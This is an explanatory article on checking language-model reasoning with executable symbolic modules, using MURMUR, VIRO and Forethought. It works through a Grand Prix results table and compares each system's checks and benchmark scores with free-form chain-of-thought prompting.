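# Executable symbolic modules for checkable language-model reasoning, compared with free-form prompting

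## What it means to check a step of reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps, such as averaging part of a column in a table, the model can work through them in ordinary prose, or it can pass them to small programs that do the filtering and arithmetic and record each result. Researchers call the second approach neuro-symbolic, because a neural network handles the language while conventional code handles the exact operations. Both approaches can produce the same answer, but they leave different things to inspect, which matters to anyone who must rely on the answer without having produced it.

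### Answers in prose

In direct prompting, the simplest method, the user gives the model a question, perhaps after a few solved examples, and the model returns only an answer. To check that answer, a reader has to solve the problem themselves.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to the solved examples in a prompt. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) represents the examples in a direct prompt as pairs (x, y) of question and answer, and those in a chain-of-thought prompt as triples (x, t, y), where t is the reasoning. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and t is the reasoning that 2 cans of 3 is 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model imitates this pattern and writes its own t before its own y. Both kinds of prompting are free-form, because the model answers in ordinary text and nothing executes outside it.

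*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, credits chain-of-thought with little beyond making the steps visible. Intermediate values appear in the running text without types or labels, and nothing tests one step before the next begins, so an early error can carry into later sentences that still read fluently. The text may also differ from the model's internal computation. A chain of thought gives a reader more information than a bare number does, but the reader still has to do all of the checking by hand.

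### Modules and derivations

A module is a named operation with a type signature, which declares the kinds of data it accepts and returns. The module `count` accepts a table and returns a number. The module `filter_eq` accepts a table, a column name and a value, and returns a table of the rows where that column has that value. Symbolic modules are ordinary code, and neural modules are calls to a model. Type signatures limit the order in which modules can be combined. For example, `count` can run on the table that `filter_eq` returns, but `filter_eq` cannot use the number from `count` as its table.

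In *MURMUR*, a system that writes sentences about tables and graphs, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2022) define a reasoning step as a triple (M, X, y), where M is the module, X is the input and y is the output. A derivation, which they call a "reasoning path", is a list of these triples in which the output of one step serves as the input to the next. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes all the steps in one go, and nothing forces a later step to use an earlier result. The triple also contains everything needed to repeat a symbolic step, so a reader can check the step by running M on X again and comparing the result with y.

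The same paper prints a table, from a dataset called LogicNLG, of the Grand Prix seasons of the German motorcycle racer Reinhold Roth:

| Year | Team | Class | Wins | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | yamaha | 350cc | 0 | 3 |
| 1980 | yamaha | 250cc | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | yamaha | 250cc | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | suzuki | 500cc | 0 | 0 |
| 1983 | yamaha | 250cc | 0 | 14 |
| 1984 | honda | 500cc | 0 | 14 |
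| 1985 | romer-juchem | 250cc | 0 | 29 |
| 1986 | hb - honda | 250cc | 0 | 10 |
| 1987 | hb - honda | 250cc | 1 | 108 |
| 1988 | hb - honda | 250cc | 0 | 158 |
| 1989 | hb - honda | 250cc | 2 | 190 |
| 1990 | hb - honda | 250cc | 0 | 52 |

Take the question of how many points Roth averaged with the hb - honda team. A derivation that answers it has three symbolic steps and a final sentence:

1. `filter_eq` (all rows, team, "hb - honda") returns five rows, 1986 to 1990.
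2. `avg` (those five rows, points) returns 103.6, because 10 + 108 + 158 + 190 + 52 = 518 and 518 / 5 = 103.6.
3. `eq` (103.6, 103.6) returns true.
4. A language model receives the derivation and writes: "Reinhold Roth averaged 103.6 points a season with HB-Honda."

The symbolic steps also fit on one line, as a nested expression that executes to true or false on the table. Such an expression is a logical form:

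`eq { avg { filter_eq { all_rows ; team ; hb - honda } ; points } ; 103.6 } = true`

The comparison in step 3 is there because the system of Saha and colleagues, which finds derivations by guided search, treats a derivation as complete when a module returns true. The comparison checks almost nothing in this case, since it cannot fail if the 103.6 on the right came from the averaging step on the left. It is useful when the figure comes from somewhere else. For example, an editor whose draft gives Roth's average as 101.6 can put that number into the same expression and get "false" back.

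In free prose, a model might write the claim as "Roth's strongest spell came with HB-Honda between 1986 and 1990. He scored 10, 108, 158, 190 and 52 points in those five seasons, 518 in all, for an average of 103.6." Every figure is right, but to confirm this a reader has to go through all twelve rows to check that exactly these five belong, compare the five copied numbers with the table, add them up and divide. "Strongest spell" could also refer to either points or wins, and no step in the prose supports it.

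Checking twelve rows by hand takes a minute or two, so it isn't worth building software to avoid it, but nobody would check twelve thousand rows that way. The derivation has three steps at either size, and a machine reruns it. The reader only has to judge whether those steps suit the question and whether the sentence fits them.

### Three questions about one answer

Checking whether an answer is right means checking whether each operation was computed correctly, whether it was the right operation for the question, and whether the final sentence matches the derivation. Each kind of error has a different remedy.

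Executable modules have their clearest advantage in computation, because an interpreter, the program that runs code, does not make the occasional arithmetic errors that accumulate when a language model calculates. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing fifty additions without an error (0.9^50 is about 0.005). Current models make errors much less often, but the risk still compounds with each addition. If errors are independent, a model that is 99.9% reliable per addition has about a 37% chance of summing a thousand rows correctly.

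A model can make computational errors even when the rest of its reasoning is sound. Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers in word problems with much larger ones and compared the chains of thought that the model wrote for the two versions. In 16 of the 25 cases they analysed, the wording was nearly identical. They concluded that the model's failures on the larger numbers were mostly errors in arithmetic rather than in its plan for solving the problem.

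The reverse also happens, as in an example from their paper. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold ones. How many are left? The chain of thought computes 93 + 39 = 132 and then 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should be added, not subtracted, so the answer is 74. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program", so if the model had written the same plan as a program, it would have returned 62 on every run.

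Questions about the Roth table can go wrong in the same way. If someone asks for Roth's average "with Honda", a filter that keeps every team name containing "honda" also includes the 1984 season, which lowers the average from 103.6 to 88.7. Both averages are computed correctly, and the right one depends on whether the person meant the manufacturer or the sponsored team. If someone asks how many seasons Roth raced, `count` over all rows returns 12 because 1982 takes up two rows, though the table covers only 11 seasons. In both cases, the types are correct and rerunning the modules gives the same numbers.

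Self-consistency, which means asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer, does not reliably help here either. According to the 2026 survey, voting works when errors vary from sample to sample and the correct answer keeps recurring, but it can confirm a misreading that most samples share. The survey presents this as a hypothesis drawn from published results and calls for a controlled test, but the logic is hard to fault. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) similarly argues that large models now recognise the objects and quantities in an input well enough, and that the open problem is determining which symbols and which program a question calls for.

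The final sentence can be wrong even when every earlier step is correct. From the correct derivation above, a model could write that Roth averaged 103.6 points "over his career" (the average over all twelve rows is 48.8) or 103.6 points "per race". Both sentences give the right number but are false. Because a language model writes the sentence, it can't be checked by rerunning a fixed definition, so a person or a program has to compare it with the derivation. This takes less work than comparing it with the table, because the reader only has to check that the sentence matches the derivation's team, column, operation and result.

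### From logical forms to program-aided prompting

The practice of interpreting a question separately from computing its answer is much older than language models. It comes from semantic parsing, which translates sentences into logical forms, formal expressions that a computer can execute. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, traces the use of logical forms to the 1960s. Early systems included LUNAR, which answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which took instructions about a toy world of blocks. Both used hand-written rules that did not generalize far beyond their narrow domains. Later parsers learned from examples, first from sentences paired with logical forms and then from questions paired only with answers.

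Liang's running example is "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which the parser translates into max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). The parser only has to understand the question, and executing the expression gives the answer, 7. His toy grammar also contains a bad rule that translates "largest" as min. The resulting expression is well formed and runs without error, but returns 2. Training on known answers teaches the parser to avoid such a rule, but it also rewards spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong reasoning. For example, if the question is how many races Roth won in the season he scored the most points, a program that takes the maximum of the wins column correctly returns 2, even though it doesn't use the points.

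Semantic parsers needed a database to run against. To answer questions about photographs, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) replaced the parsers' exact operations with small neural networks and kept the type signatures. Its `attend` module takes an image and returns an attention, a heat map over the image's regions. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two `attend` modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third module shifts the circle map upward, a fourth intersects it with the red-shape map, and a fifth outputs whether there is any overlap. Written out, these steps look just like a derivation, but Andreas and colleagues called the approach "crucially not logical" because the values passed between modules are continuous and become discrete only in the final answer.

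*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) applies the design to written passages. The system parses "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" into `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`, and its types prevent the parser from building an ill-formed program. The values are soft here too. `filter` returns weights over the words of the passage, and `count` returns a probability for each number from 0 to 9. Soft values let the researchers train the whole chain from final answers, but they seriously limit checking, because rerunning `filter` reproduces the same weights without showing whether they are correct, and no definition of the correct weights exists.

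A module can have a sensible name and a declared type, and contribute to a correct final answer, without doing what its name describes. The only way to find out is to have people mark the correct outputs, as Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) did for 536 image questions in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They gave the network the correct program for each question so that parsing errors could not affect the result. They then scored every module on whether it picked out the right regions of the image, using F1, for which the best attainable average was 0.89. One version of the network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with a module score of only 0.11. Its counting module had direct access to the image features and enough capacity to do work meant for `find` and `filter`. With a simpler counting module and extra training, the module score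 rose to 0.47, at 68.7% accuracy.

Language models that could write code made exact operations possible again. In November 2022, Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each had a model write its reasoning as a Python program and used an interpreter to do the calculation, which raised accuracy on arithmetic problems. Gao and colleagues left the final answer, y, out of the solved examples in their prompts because the interpreter computes it. Each example is a pair (x, t), where x is the question and t is the reasoning, written in a mix of prose and code. Both groups favoured variable names like `money_left`, which link each line to something in the question.

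The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists variants that soon followed, including Binder, which translates questions into the database language SQL, and Chain of Code, in which the language model simulates the lines that an interpreter cannot run. The simulated lines lack an interpreter's guarantee of correct execution. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) adds Logic-LM, which sends formulas to a logic solver, and ViperGPT, which generates Python code that calls vision models as functions.

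The system of Saha and colleagues (December 2022) restricts its table modules to a fixed list of 29 functions written in advance, and uses a language model (OPT-175B) only for the writing. Anyone who has learned the list can read every derivation the system produces, whereas a Python program can contain anything, so each one is new to its reader. However, the system cannot express anything the list does not cover.

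The scores of all these systems up to 2022 are out of date because later models are much stronger than the ones they ran on, but the design is still in use. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which models write, run and revise programs over long tasks, and others in which a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of an argument. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, check and revise some of their own reasoning in prose. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* takes seriously the possibility that this could become reliable enough to make external checks largely optional, but cautions that a visible reasoning trace does not reveal the mechanism that produced the answer. Running the code is also a limited check, and Fu and colleagues still list "semantic verification beyond executable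 feedback" among the field's open problems.

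## The modules: operations, types and what each one guarantees

Rerunning a symbolic step confirms that the module did what its definition requires, so the check is only as good as the definition. Saha and colleagues wrote each of MURMUR's 29 table modules as a Python function. The table below gives each module's signature (a bool is a true-or-false value) and shows its result on the twelve rows of the Roth table.

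| Modules | Signature | On the Roth table |
|---|---|---|
| `filter_eq`, `filter_not_eq` | table, string, string → table | Class equal to 250cc: 9 rows. Not equal: the other 3. |
| `filter_greater`, `filter_greater_eq` | table, string, number → table | Points above 14: 5 rows. 14 or more: 7 rows. |
| `filter_lesser`, `filter_lesser_eq` | table, string, number → table | Points below 10: 4 rows. 10 or fewer: 5 rows. |
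| `filter_all` | table, string → table | All 12 rows, whatever the column. |
| `arg_max`, `arg_min` | table, string → row | Most points: the 1989 row. Fewest: the 1982 suzuki row. |
| `max`, `min`, `avg`, `sum` | table, string → number | Points: 190, 0, 48.83 and 586. |
| `count` | table → number | 12. |
| `all_eq`, `all_not_eq` | table, string, string → bool | Every class is 250cc: false. No class is 125cc: true. |
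| `all_greater`, `all_greater_eq` | table, string, number → bool | Every row above 0 points: false. Every row at 0 or more: true. |
| `all_less`, `all_less_eq` | table, string, number → bool | Every row below 190 points: false. Every row at 190 or fewer: true. |
| `most_eq`, `most_not_eq` | table, string, string → bool | Most classes are 250cc: true (9 of 12). Most are not: false. |
| `most_greater`, `most_greater_eq` | table, string, number → bool | Most rows above 100 points: false (3 of 12). Most at 4 or more: true (10 of 12). |
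| `most_less`, `most_less_eq` | table, string, number → bool | Most rows below 100 points: true (9 of 12). Most at 3 or fewer: false (2 of 12). |
| `only` | table → bool | Exactly one row has more than 1 win: true. |
| `hop` | row, string → string | Year in the row with the most points: 1989. |
| `eq` | string, string → bool | That year equals 1989: true. |

`hop` returns one cell from a row. If `arg_max` has picked the row with the most points, `hop` gives 1989 for the year and hb - honda for the team. `filter_all` leaves the table unchanged and only marks a claim as applying to the whole table.

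### What the signatures leave open

The signatures prevent some mistakes, such as filtering a number, but allow many others. A column name is just a string, so `avg` accepts both the points column and the year column. For the year column it returns 1984.6, the mean of the calendar years, which is not a useful result.

The written definitions also have gaps. The one for `arg_min` does not specify which row to return in a tie, and ten of the twelve rows are tied at 0 wins. An implementation that takes the first of them would return the 1979 row, and a language model could then write that Roth had his fewest wins in 1979. Saha and colleagues count it as an advantage that shuffling a table's rows cannot change a result, because the modules treat the table as a set. With tied rows, that holds only if the code breaks the tie without using row order.

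The `most_` tests have no stated threshold. The team hb - honda has five of the twelve rows, more than any other team but fewer than half. `most_eq` should return true for hb - honda if "most" means the largest share and false if it means more than half, and either reading is reasonable.

`eq` takes two strings, but `avg`, `max` and `count` return numbers, so the logical form that compares Roth's average with 103.6 would fail a strict type check. The paper's separate list of permitted transitions does allow a number to lead to a true-or-false value. Read literally, `eq` is also too exact for ordinary writing. The average over all twelve rows is 48.8333..., so a sentence that sensibly rounds it to 48.8 would fail the comparison. Saha and colleagues modelled their list on the functions that *Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined for a dataset of 10,753 sentences about Wikipedia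 tables, each paired with a logical form. MURMUR's list lacks the earlier list's `round_eq`, which allows small differences.

A reader who knows only a module's name and signature may therefore be wrong about what it computed.

### The trouble with `hop`

*Logic2Text* also leaves a definition loose despite several rounds of checking. Its `hop` takes a row and a column and returns an "object", a deliberately vague type. Wikipedia cells mix numbers, dates and text, so the code works out what a cell contains when it runs. Crowd workers wrote the sentences and answered questions about them. The researchers derived logical forms from those answers, executed each one and kept only those that came out true. Other workers then compared a plain-language version of each logical form with its sentence. Two graduate students later examined 200 examples of each type of claim and judged at least 90% correct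 in every type.

None of this tested whether each function received the type of input it was defined for. Alonso and Agirre (2023), in *Automatic Logical Forms Improve Fidelity in Table-to-Text Generation*, found that in 25% of the examples, or roughly 2,700, `hop` runs on a set of rows instead of a single row. One such example compares the enrolments of two American colleges, and half of it reads:

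`hop { filter_eq { all_rows ; institution ; mercy college } ; enrollment }`

`filter_eq` returns a table, which `hop` should not accept under its own definition. The code evidently accepted it anyway, and this doesn't affect the answer here because the table has only one row for Mercy College. But using the same pattern to find the team in 1982 in the Roth table selects two rows, one for yamaha and one for suzuki, and the definition doesn't specify which team `hop` returns.

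The ambiguity caused problems for Alonso and Agirre when they were training a model to write logical forms, so they restricted `hop` to single rows and added `hop_first`, which takes the value from the first row of a set. They also found that functions such as `eq` each had two implementations under one name, one for numbers and dates and another for other text. They gave the text versions their own names, such as `filter_str_eq`, and converted the whole dataset with a script.

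The new names identify which code runs, but readers still need to know what it does. `hop_first` depends on row order, so it returns yamaha for 1982 but would return suzuki if the two rows were swapped. `filter_str_eq` keeps every row whose cell contains the given text, even alongside other text. In Alonso and Agirre's example, filtering a football team's results for "w" finds the games it won, since those cells begin with "w", but it would also find any game recorded as a "draw". On the Roth table, a partial match for "honda" gives the 88.7 average from earlier, while an exact match leaves only the 1984 season and an average of 14.

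### How much one step may do

A MURMUR module performs one operation from a fixed list. Other systems allow larger or less restricted steps, which changes what a reader must know and how many mistakes software can catch before anything runs.

Atomic SQL steps are medium-sized modules. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduces Plan-of-SQLs, a system in which a language model plans in plain language and then translates each step into a query. A step may contain at most one condition, on at most one column. Keeping the hb - honda rows is one step, and keeping only the 250cc races among them would be another. SQL already defines the operations, so nobody has to write definitions for them. The size limit is an instruction in the planning prompt, so it holds only if the model follows it.

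Python has no such limit. A model can answer the question about Roth's average in a single line, `t[t.team == "hb - honda"].points.mean()`, or write forty lines with loops and its own helper functions. But a misspelt variable or a missing argument usually causes an error only when the program reaches that line.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, measured how often this goes wrong in questions about images. The task is to draw a box around whatever a phrase describes, such as a person to the left of an elephant. ViperGPT has a language model write free Python for this. VIRO, released in January 2026, allows only eleven operators:

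- `FIND` detects objects by name, and `PROPERTY` keeps those with a given attribute, such as a colour.
- `LOCATE`, `ORDER`, `SIZE` and `ABSOLUTE_DEPTH` select objects by position, rank, size or distance from the camera.
- `FIND_DIRECTION`, `FIND_NEAR`, `FIND_INSIDE` and `RELATIVE_DEPTH` select objects by their relation to other objects.
- `RESULT` ends the program and returns the box.

Before a program runs, a validator checks it line by line. Each line must assign the output of one known operator to a new variable, supply every required argument and use only variables from earlier lines. Some arguments can take only certain values. For example, a rank must be a positive whole number, and a direction must be left, right, top or bottom. The program must end with a single `RESULT`. If the program breaks a rule, the language model receives an error message and tries again, up to five times.

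Park and colleagues measured the share of queries for which each system failed to produce a working program. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the programs in every row except the last, which used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test set | VIRO | ViperGPT |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 0.07% | 3.45% |
| RefCOCO+, people | 0.00% | 6.83% |
| RefCOCOg | 0.30% | 6.03% |
| RefAdv (adversarial phrases) | 0.59% | 11.47% |
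| RefCOCOg, smaller model | 0.34% | 41.82% |

The abstract puts VIRO's failure rate at no more than 0.3%, but the paper's appendix gives 0.59% for RefAdv and 0.38% for the RefCOCOg test, which the main text puts at 0.30%. These discrepancies are tiny next to the gap between the systems. The last row is the most striking, because free Python became nearly unusable with the weaker model while the closed list was barely affected. Today's best models write much more reliable code than either model in the table, so the gap is probably narrower for them. VIRO also has both a smaller language and a validator that lets the model correct its mistakes, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

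A program that runs can still pick the wrong object. On RefCOCOg, VIRO drew the right box for 66.3% of phrases and ViperGPT for 61.7%. Counting only the queries on which each system's program ran, the figures are 66.6% and 65.7%, so most of VIRO's lead there came from having more programs that ran. On RefCOCO, VIRO led by about five points even among working programs. Both systems were far behind Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model that answers directly from the image, which scored 89.0% on RefCOCOg and 94.3% on RefCOCO. The paper classes that model as fully supervised because it was trained on annotated data for this task, whereas the programs relied on a general-purpose object detector with no such training.

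### Modules that no interpreter can certify

The weak point in VIRO's programs is `FIND`, which a validator cannot check. `FIND` calls a neural network to locate an object, such as an elephant, and rerunning it proves as little as it did for the older neural modules. `FIND_DIRECTION` compares the coordinates of boxes, so anyone can rerun it to confirm that one box lies to the left of another. If the network puts the box around a grey car instead of the elephant, `FIND_DIRECTION` will still compare the coordinates exactly, but for the wrong object.

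A type signature guarantees even less when the output is text. In MURMUR's version for graphs, the neural module that merges two sentences always returns a string, as its signature requires, but annotators judged only 64% of 22 outputs fully correct.

Park and colleagues' response was to have a second network check the first. The detector inside `FIND` proposes boxes, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, examines each one. For a cropped box I and a label l, the check computes

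`S(l | I) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(s(I, l)/τ) / [exp(s(I, l)/τ) + exp(s(I, cₖ)/τ)]`

Here s is CLIP's similarity score, c₁ to c_K are K common categories used as rivals to the label, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. Each term is the probability that the crop shows the label and not that rival, and S is the average of these probabilities. A crop that resembles an elephant and each rival equally scores 0.5. `FIND` discards boxes that score below a threshold, and if none remain, the program stops and reports that the object is absent. CLIP tends to give common labels such as "person" higher scores than rare ones, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each label using 5,000 object images.

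VIRO's checks were tested on images that did not contain the object named in the phrase. ViperGPT correctly returned nothing in only 0.2% of these cases, partly because its instructions tell it to fall back on the whole image when it detects no object. VIRO's operators got 38.9% right without any checks. Adding the CLIP check and the tests of spatial relations raised this to 50.2%, so VIRO still drew a box in about half of these images. The checks also rejected some correct boxes, and accuracy on images that did contain the object fell from 74.6% to 71.9%.

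### Contracts

A contract is a formal condition that a module's output must satisfy before the next step may use it. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, July 2026) attaches one to every module in its system. A contract can restrict an output's form (a valid data record with the right fields), its values (a name taken from a request must appear in the request) or its meaning (a list of tasks must cover everything the user asked for). When an output breaks its contract, the system retries the module, tries an alternative or stops with an error. It also records which module failed and its input.

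Suppose a neural module is given a question about Roth's average "with Honda" and returns the team name to filter on. A contract could require that name to appear in the team column. It would reject "Honda Racing", which matches no row, but it would accept both "honda" and "hb - honda", even though the person meant only one of them.

Forethought handles tool calling, in which a model must turn a request into calls to software functions with the right parameters. In one example, the user has already moved a report into a folder and now asks for any mention of revenue in the report. A small language model splits the request into two tasks, entering the folder and searching the file, and another decides which task depends on which. Ordinary code then checks the dependencies for loops and sorts the tasks. It also looks up the folder and file names that the system saved on the earlier turn, and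 issues a call only once every parameter has a value.

Bhat and colleagues use this division to separate what they guarantee from what they measure. The symbolic steps guarantee by construction that the ordering respects the dependencies the model supplied and that no call is sent with a parameter missing. Testing is needed to establish whether those dependencies and values were correct. In another of their examples, a customer exchanges items from a delivered order, and the system holds one list of the old items and one of the new. Both are valid lists of item codes, so a format check alone could not detect whether the model had swapped them.

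The five learned modules are copies of Gemma 12B, a small open model, each fine-tuned for one job. On held-out examples, their outputs exactly matched the expected ones 92.5% of the time on average, up from 76.4% before fine-tuning. The module that orders independent tasks did best, with no errors, and the one that proposes how to meet an unmet prerequisite did worst, at 87.4%. If errors were independent, a request that used each module once would have no errors about 73% of the time, before any retries. The test examples and training data were both synthetic, so real requests could well be harder. The paper does not measure how often an output satisfies its contract but is still wrong, which would be the most useful figure.

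Bhat and colleagues tested the whole system on four benchmark suites: τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company; versions 3 and 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL); and LiveMCPBench. They ran five models with and without Forethought and averaged the six resulting scores.

| Base model | Alone | With Forethought | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
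| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.9 | 72.9 | 109% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.2 | 72.7 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 6% |

The median gain is 32%, but the change in spread matters more. The models scored between 34.9 and 72.3 alone, and within five points of each other with Forethought. That makes sense, because the same five fine-tuned modules did the planning for every model, and the base model wrote its response from their record. The comparison is therefore between a model and a larger system containing that model plus five others, and the paper does not report the cost of the extra calls. Haiku did slightly worse with Forethought on LiveMCPBench and on version 3 of BFCL.

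The best score, 76.8, is about the same as the 76.7 that Claude Opus 4.7 reached alone. Bhat and colleagues ran each configuration only once and treat differences of about a point as noise. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 with Forethought beat DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, by 34 points. But R1 scored 16 points below plain V3 on the same tests, which suggests that it struggled with the format of tool calls, so the result is weak evidence about the value of long reasoning in prose. Three of the four authors are affiliated with the company CoreThink AI, so a replication by an outside group would be stronger evidence than a repeat of their own runs.

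Their most informative experiment kept the modules but removed the contracts, prerequisite checks and recovery steps, so each module passed its output straight to the next. On three of the tests, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 59.3 alone, 77.7 with the full system and 39.1 with the unchecked chain. On version 4 of BFCL, the unchecked chain scored 14.0, against 61.0 for the model alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.1 alone, 82.4 with the full system and 66.4 with the unchecked chain. Splitting a task into modules without these safeguards therefore helped Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. Because the experiment removed all the safeguards at once, it can't show how much of the benefit came from detecting bad outputs and how much from retrying them.

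The contracts also cover only the record that the modules produce. The base model receives this record as context and writes the final response, so it can leave out or misuse part of a record that passed every check. Bhat and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

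## Composing modules by search

Even with reliable modules, a system still has to determine which ones to run, in what order and on which columns. Plan-of-SQLs and Forethought leave most of those decisions to language models. MURMUR instead uses a search that builds many candidate derivations step by step, scores them and keeps the best. Its task is to write true and informative sentences about a table, with no question to answer, so the search also has to determine what is worth computing.

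### Two steps on the Roth table

The search follows a module grammar, a short list of rules about which types of output can follow which. Saha and colleagues use these rules for tables:

- A table can lead to another table, a row, a number or a true-or-false value.
- A row can lead to a string or a number.
- A string or a number can lead to a true-or-false value.

The search keeps a queue of partial derivations, which at first holds only the full table, and repeats this cycle:

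1. Take a partial derivation from the front of the queue.
2. Read the type of its latest output.
3. Look up which types the grammar allows next.
4. List every module that produces one of those types.
5. Pair each module with every plausible input, such as each numeric column for `arg_max`.
6. Score all the extended derivations with a value function and keep the best b of them in the queue.

Saha and colleagues set b, the beam size, to 20. A derivation is complete when its last module returns true. If that module returns false, the derivation cannot continue, because no rule extends a true-or-false value. At the end, the search returns as many of the best complete derivations as the user asked for.

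The Roth table is small, but the first cycle has hundreds of options. `filter_eq` alone can use 32 pairs of a column and a value: 11 different years, 5 teams, 3 classes, 3 win totals and 10 points totals. The filters for "greater" and "less" need a numeric column, which leaves the 24 pairs for year, wins and points. The table below counts every option, assuming that all comparison values come from the Roth table's cells. The last column counts the options in a second cycle, after the search has applied `filter_eq` to keep the ten rows with 0 wins.

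| Output of the next step | Modules | Options from the full table | Options from the winless rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 7 | 165 | 129 |
| Row | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Number | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| True or false | 13 | 321 | 249 |
| Total | 27 | 505 | 397 |

While a derivation ends in a table, the types rule out only `hop` and `eq`, since the other 27 modules all accept a table. The types rule out many more modules once the result is no longer a table. If the first step is `arg_min` on points, the result is the 1982 suzuki row, and only `hop` accepts a row, with a choice of five columns. If `hop` then returns the team, only `eq` can follow. This derivation is one of the paper's examples, and it produces the statement that Roth scored the fewest points in the year he was on the suzuki team.

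A table of twelve rows has tens of thousands of well-typed two-step derivations. Requiring them to be true still leaves too many choices. If "most" means more than half, 84 of the 321 true-or-false options in the first cycle already return true, so each is a complete derivation after one step. Thirty of the 84 show only that most rows differ from some value, for example that most of Roth's entries were not with suzuki.

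### Scoring what is worth saying

The value function has to rank an average of Roth's points above a sum of the years. `sum` accepts the year column, and the years in the ten winless rows add up to 19,839, so comparing the result with that number returns true. A sentence stating this total would be correct but of no interest to readers.

For tables, the value function is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It reads the table and a partial derivation and estimates the probability that the derivation is "correct". Saha and colleagues trained it on 221 derivations for 100 tables from the Logic2Text dataset, which had come from human annotation. One of their illustrations uses the Roth table:

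`eq { avg { filter_eq { all_rows ; wins ; 0 } ; points } ; 29 }`

Cutting this derivation after each step gives shorter derivations that count as correct examples, such as the filter alone and the filter followed by the average. To make incorrect examples, the researchers replaced the module at the current step with another of the same type or changed its inputs. In the illustration, the average of points becomes the sum of years or the average of wins, and the filter for 0 wins becomes a filter for 3 points. The 221 derivations produced 1,498 examples, of which 769 were correct and 729 incorrect.

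The label "incorrect" is misleading, because the altered derivations still run and the label means only that the annotator had not chosen them. Some deserve it, such as the average of wins over rows that all have 0 wins, but others don't. For example, swapping `max` for `min` turns a racer's best points total into his worst, which may be just as worth reporting, but the classifier learns to give it a lower score. Saha and colleagues call their value function a "saliency metric", which better describes what it learns.

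The classifier also doesn't take the question as input. It can learn that people tend to report average points, but it can't determine whether a particular reader wants the average for Honda or Yamaha. Using this search for question answering would require a score that depends on the question.

BERT reads the table's rows in sequence, so shuffling them could change its score, even though the modules' results would stay the same (ties aside). In practice, row order made little difference. Saha and colleagues ran the system on three random row orders, and the variance in its scores rounded to 0.0.

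MURMUR's version for graphs faces a narrower choice. Its input is a set of facts, such as an airport's owner and the length of its runway. One neural module turns each fact into a sentence, and another merges sentences two at a time until every fact is covered. The module is never in doubt, so the value function only has to choose which sentences to merge. For a merged sentence y that covers a set of facts G, the score is

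`S(G, y) = α × fluency(y) + (1 − α) × ½ [P(G entails y) + P(y entails G)]`

Fluency is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the language model assigns to the sentence's tokens, and a separate model estimates the two entailment probabilities. If the facts don't entail the sentence, it has probably added something, and if the sentence doesn't entail the facts, it has probably left something out. The researchers set α to 0.05, so fluency has little effect on the score. The entailment model checks the merged sentence against the sentences that the first neural module generated from the facts, not against the facts in their original form, so a merged sentence that repeats an error in them can still score well.

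### What each part contributed

Saha and colleagues measured the parts of the table system with BLEU, which compares a generated sentence with a reference sentence written by a person. BLEU-3 gives a score from 0 to 100 by combining the shares of single words, word pairs and word triples in the generated sentence that also appear in the reference, and it penalizes output that is too short.

BLEU is a poor measure of truth. Suppose the reference is "Roth scored the most points in 1989". Changing the year to 1988 makes the sentence false, but it still matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs and 4 of 5 triples, for a BLEU-3 score of 83. "He averaged 103.6 with HB-Honda" is true but scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference. A table supports many true sentences, so a system can lose most of its BLEU score by stating a different fact from the reference.

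With that caveat, these are the results on the LogicNLG test set. The language model OPT-175B wrote the final sentences in every case.

| System | BLEU-3 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 8.6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 8.8 |
| Derivation written in one pass by a fine-tuned model | 9.5 |
| MURMUR with random choices within the grammar | 10.6 |
| MURMUR with its value function | 11.2 |

Random choices within the grammar account for 2.0 points of MURMUR's 2.6-point lead over direct prompting. The value function adds the other 0.6, though BLEU may overstate this contribution, because the classifier learned to pick the facts that annotators had picked for similar tables and BLEU rewards choosing the same fact as the reference. So most of the measured gain comes from having well-typed derivations that run, and relatively little from choosing well among them.

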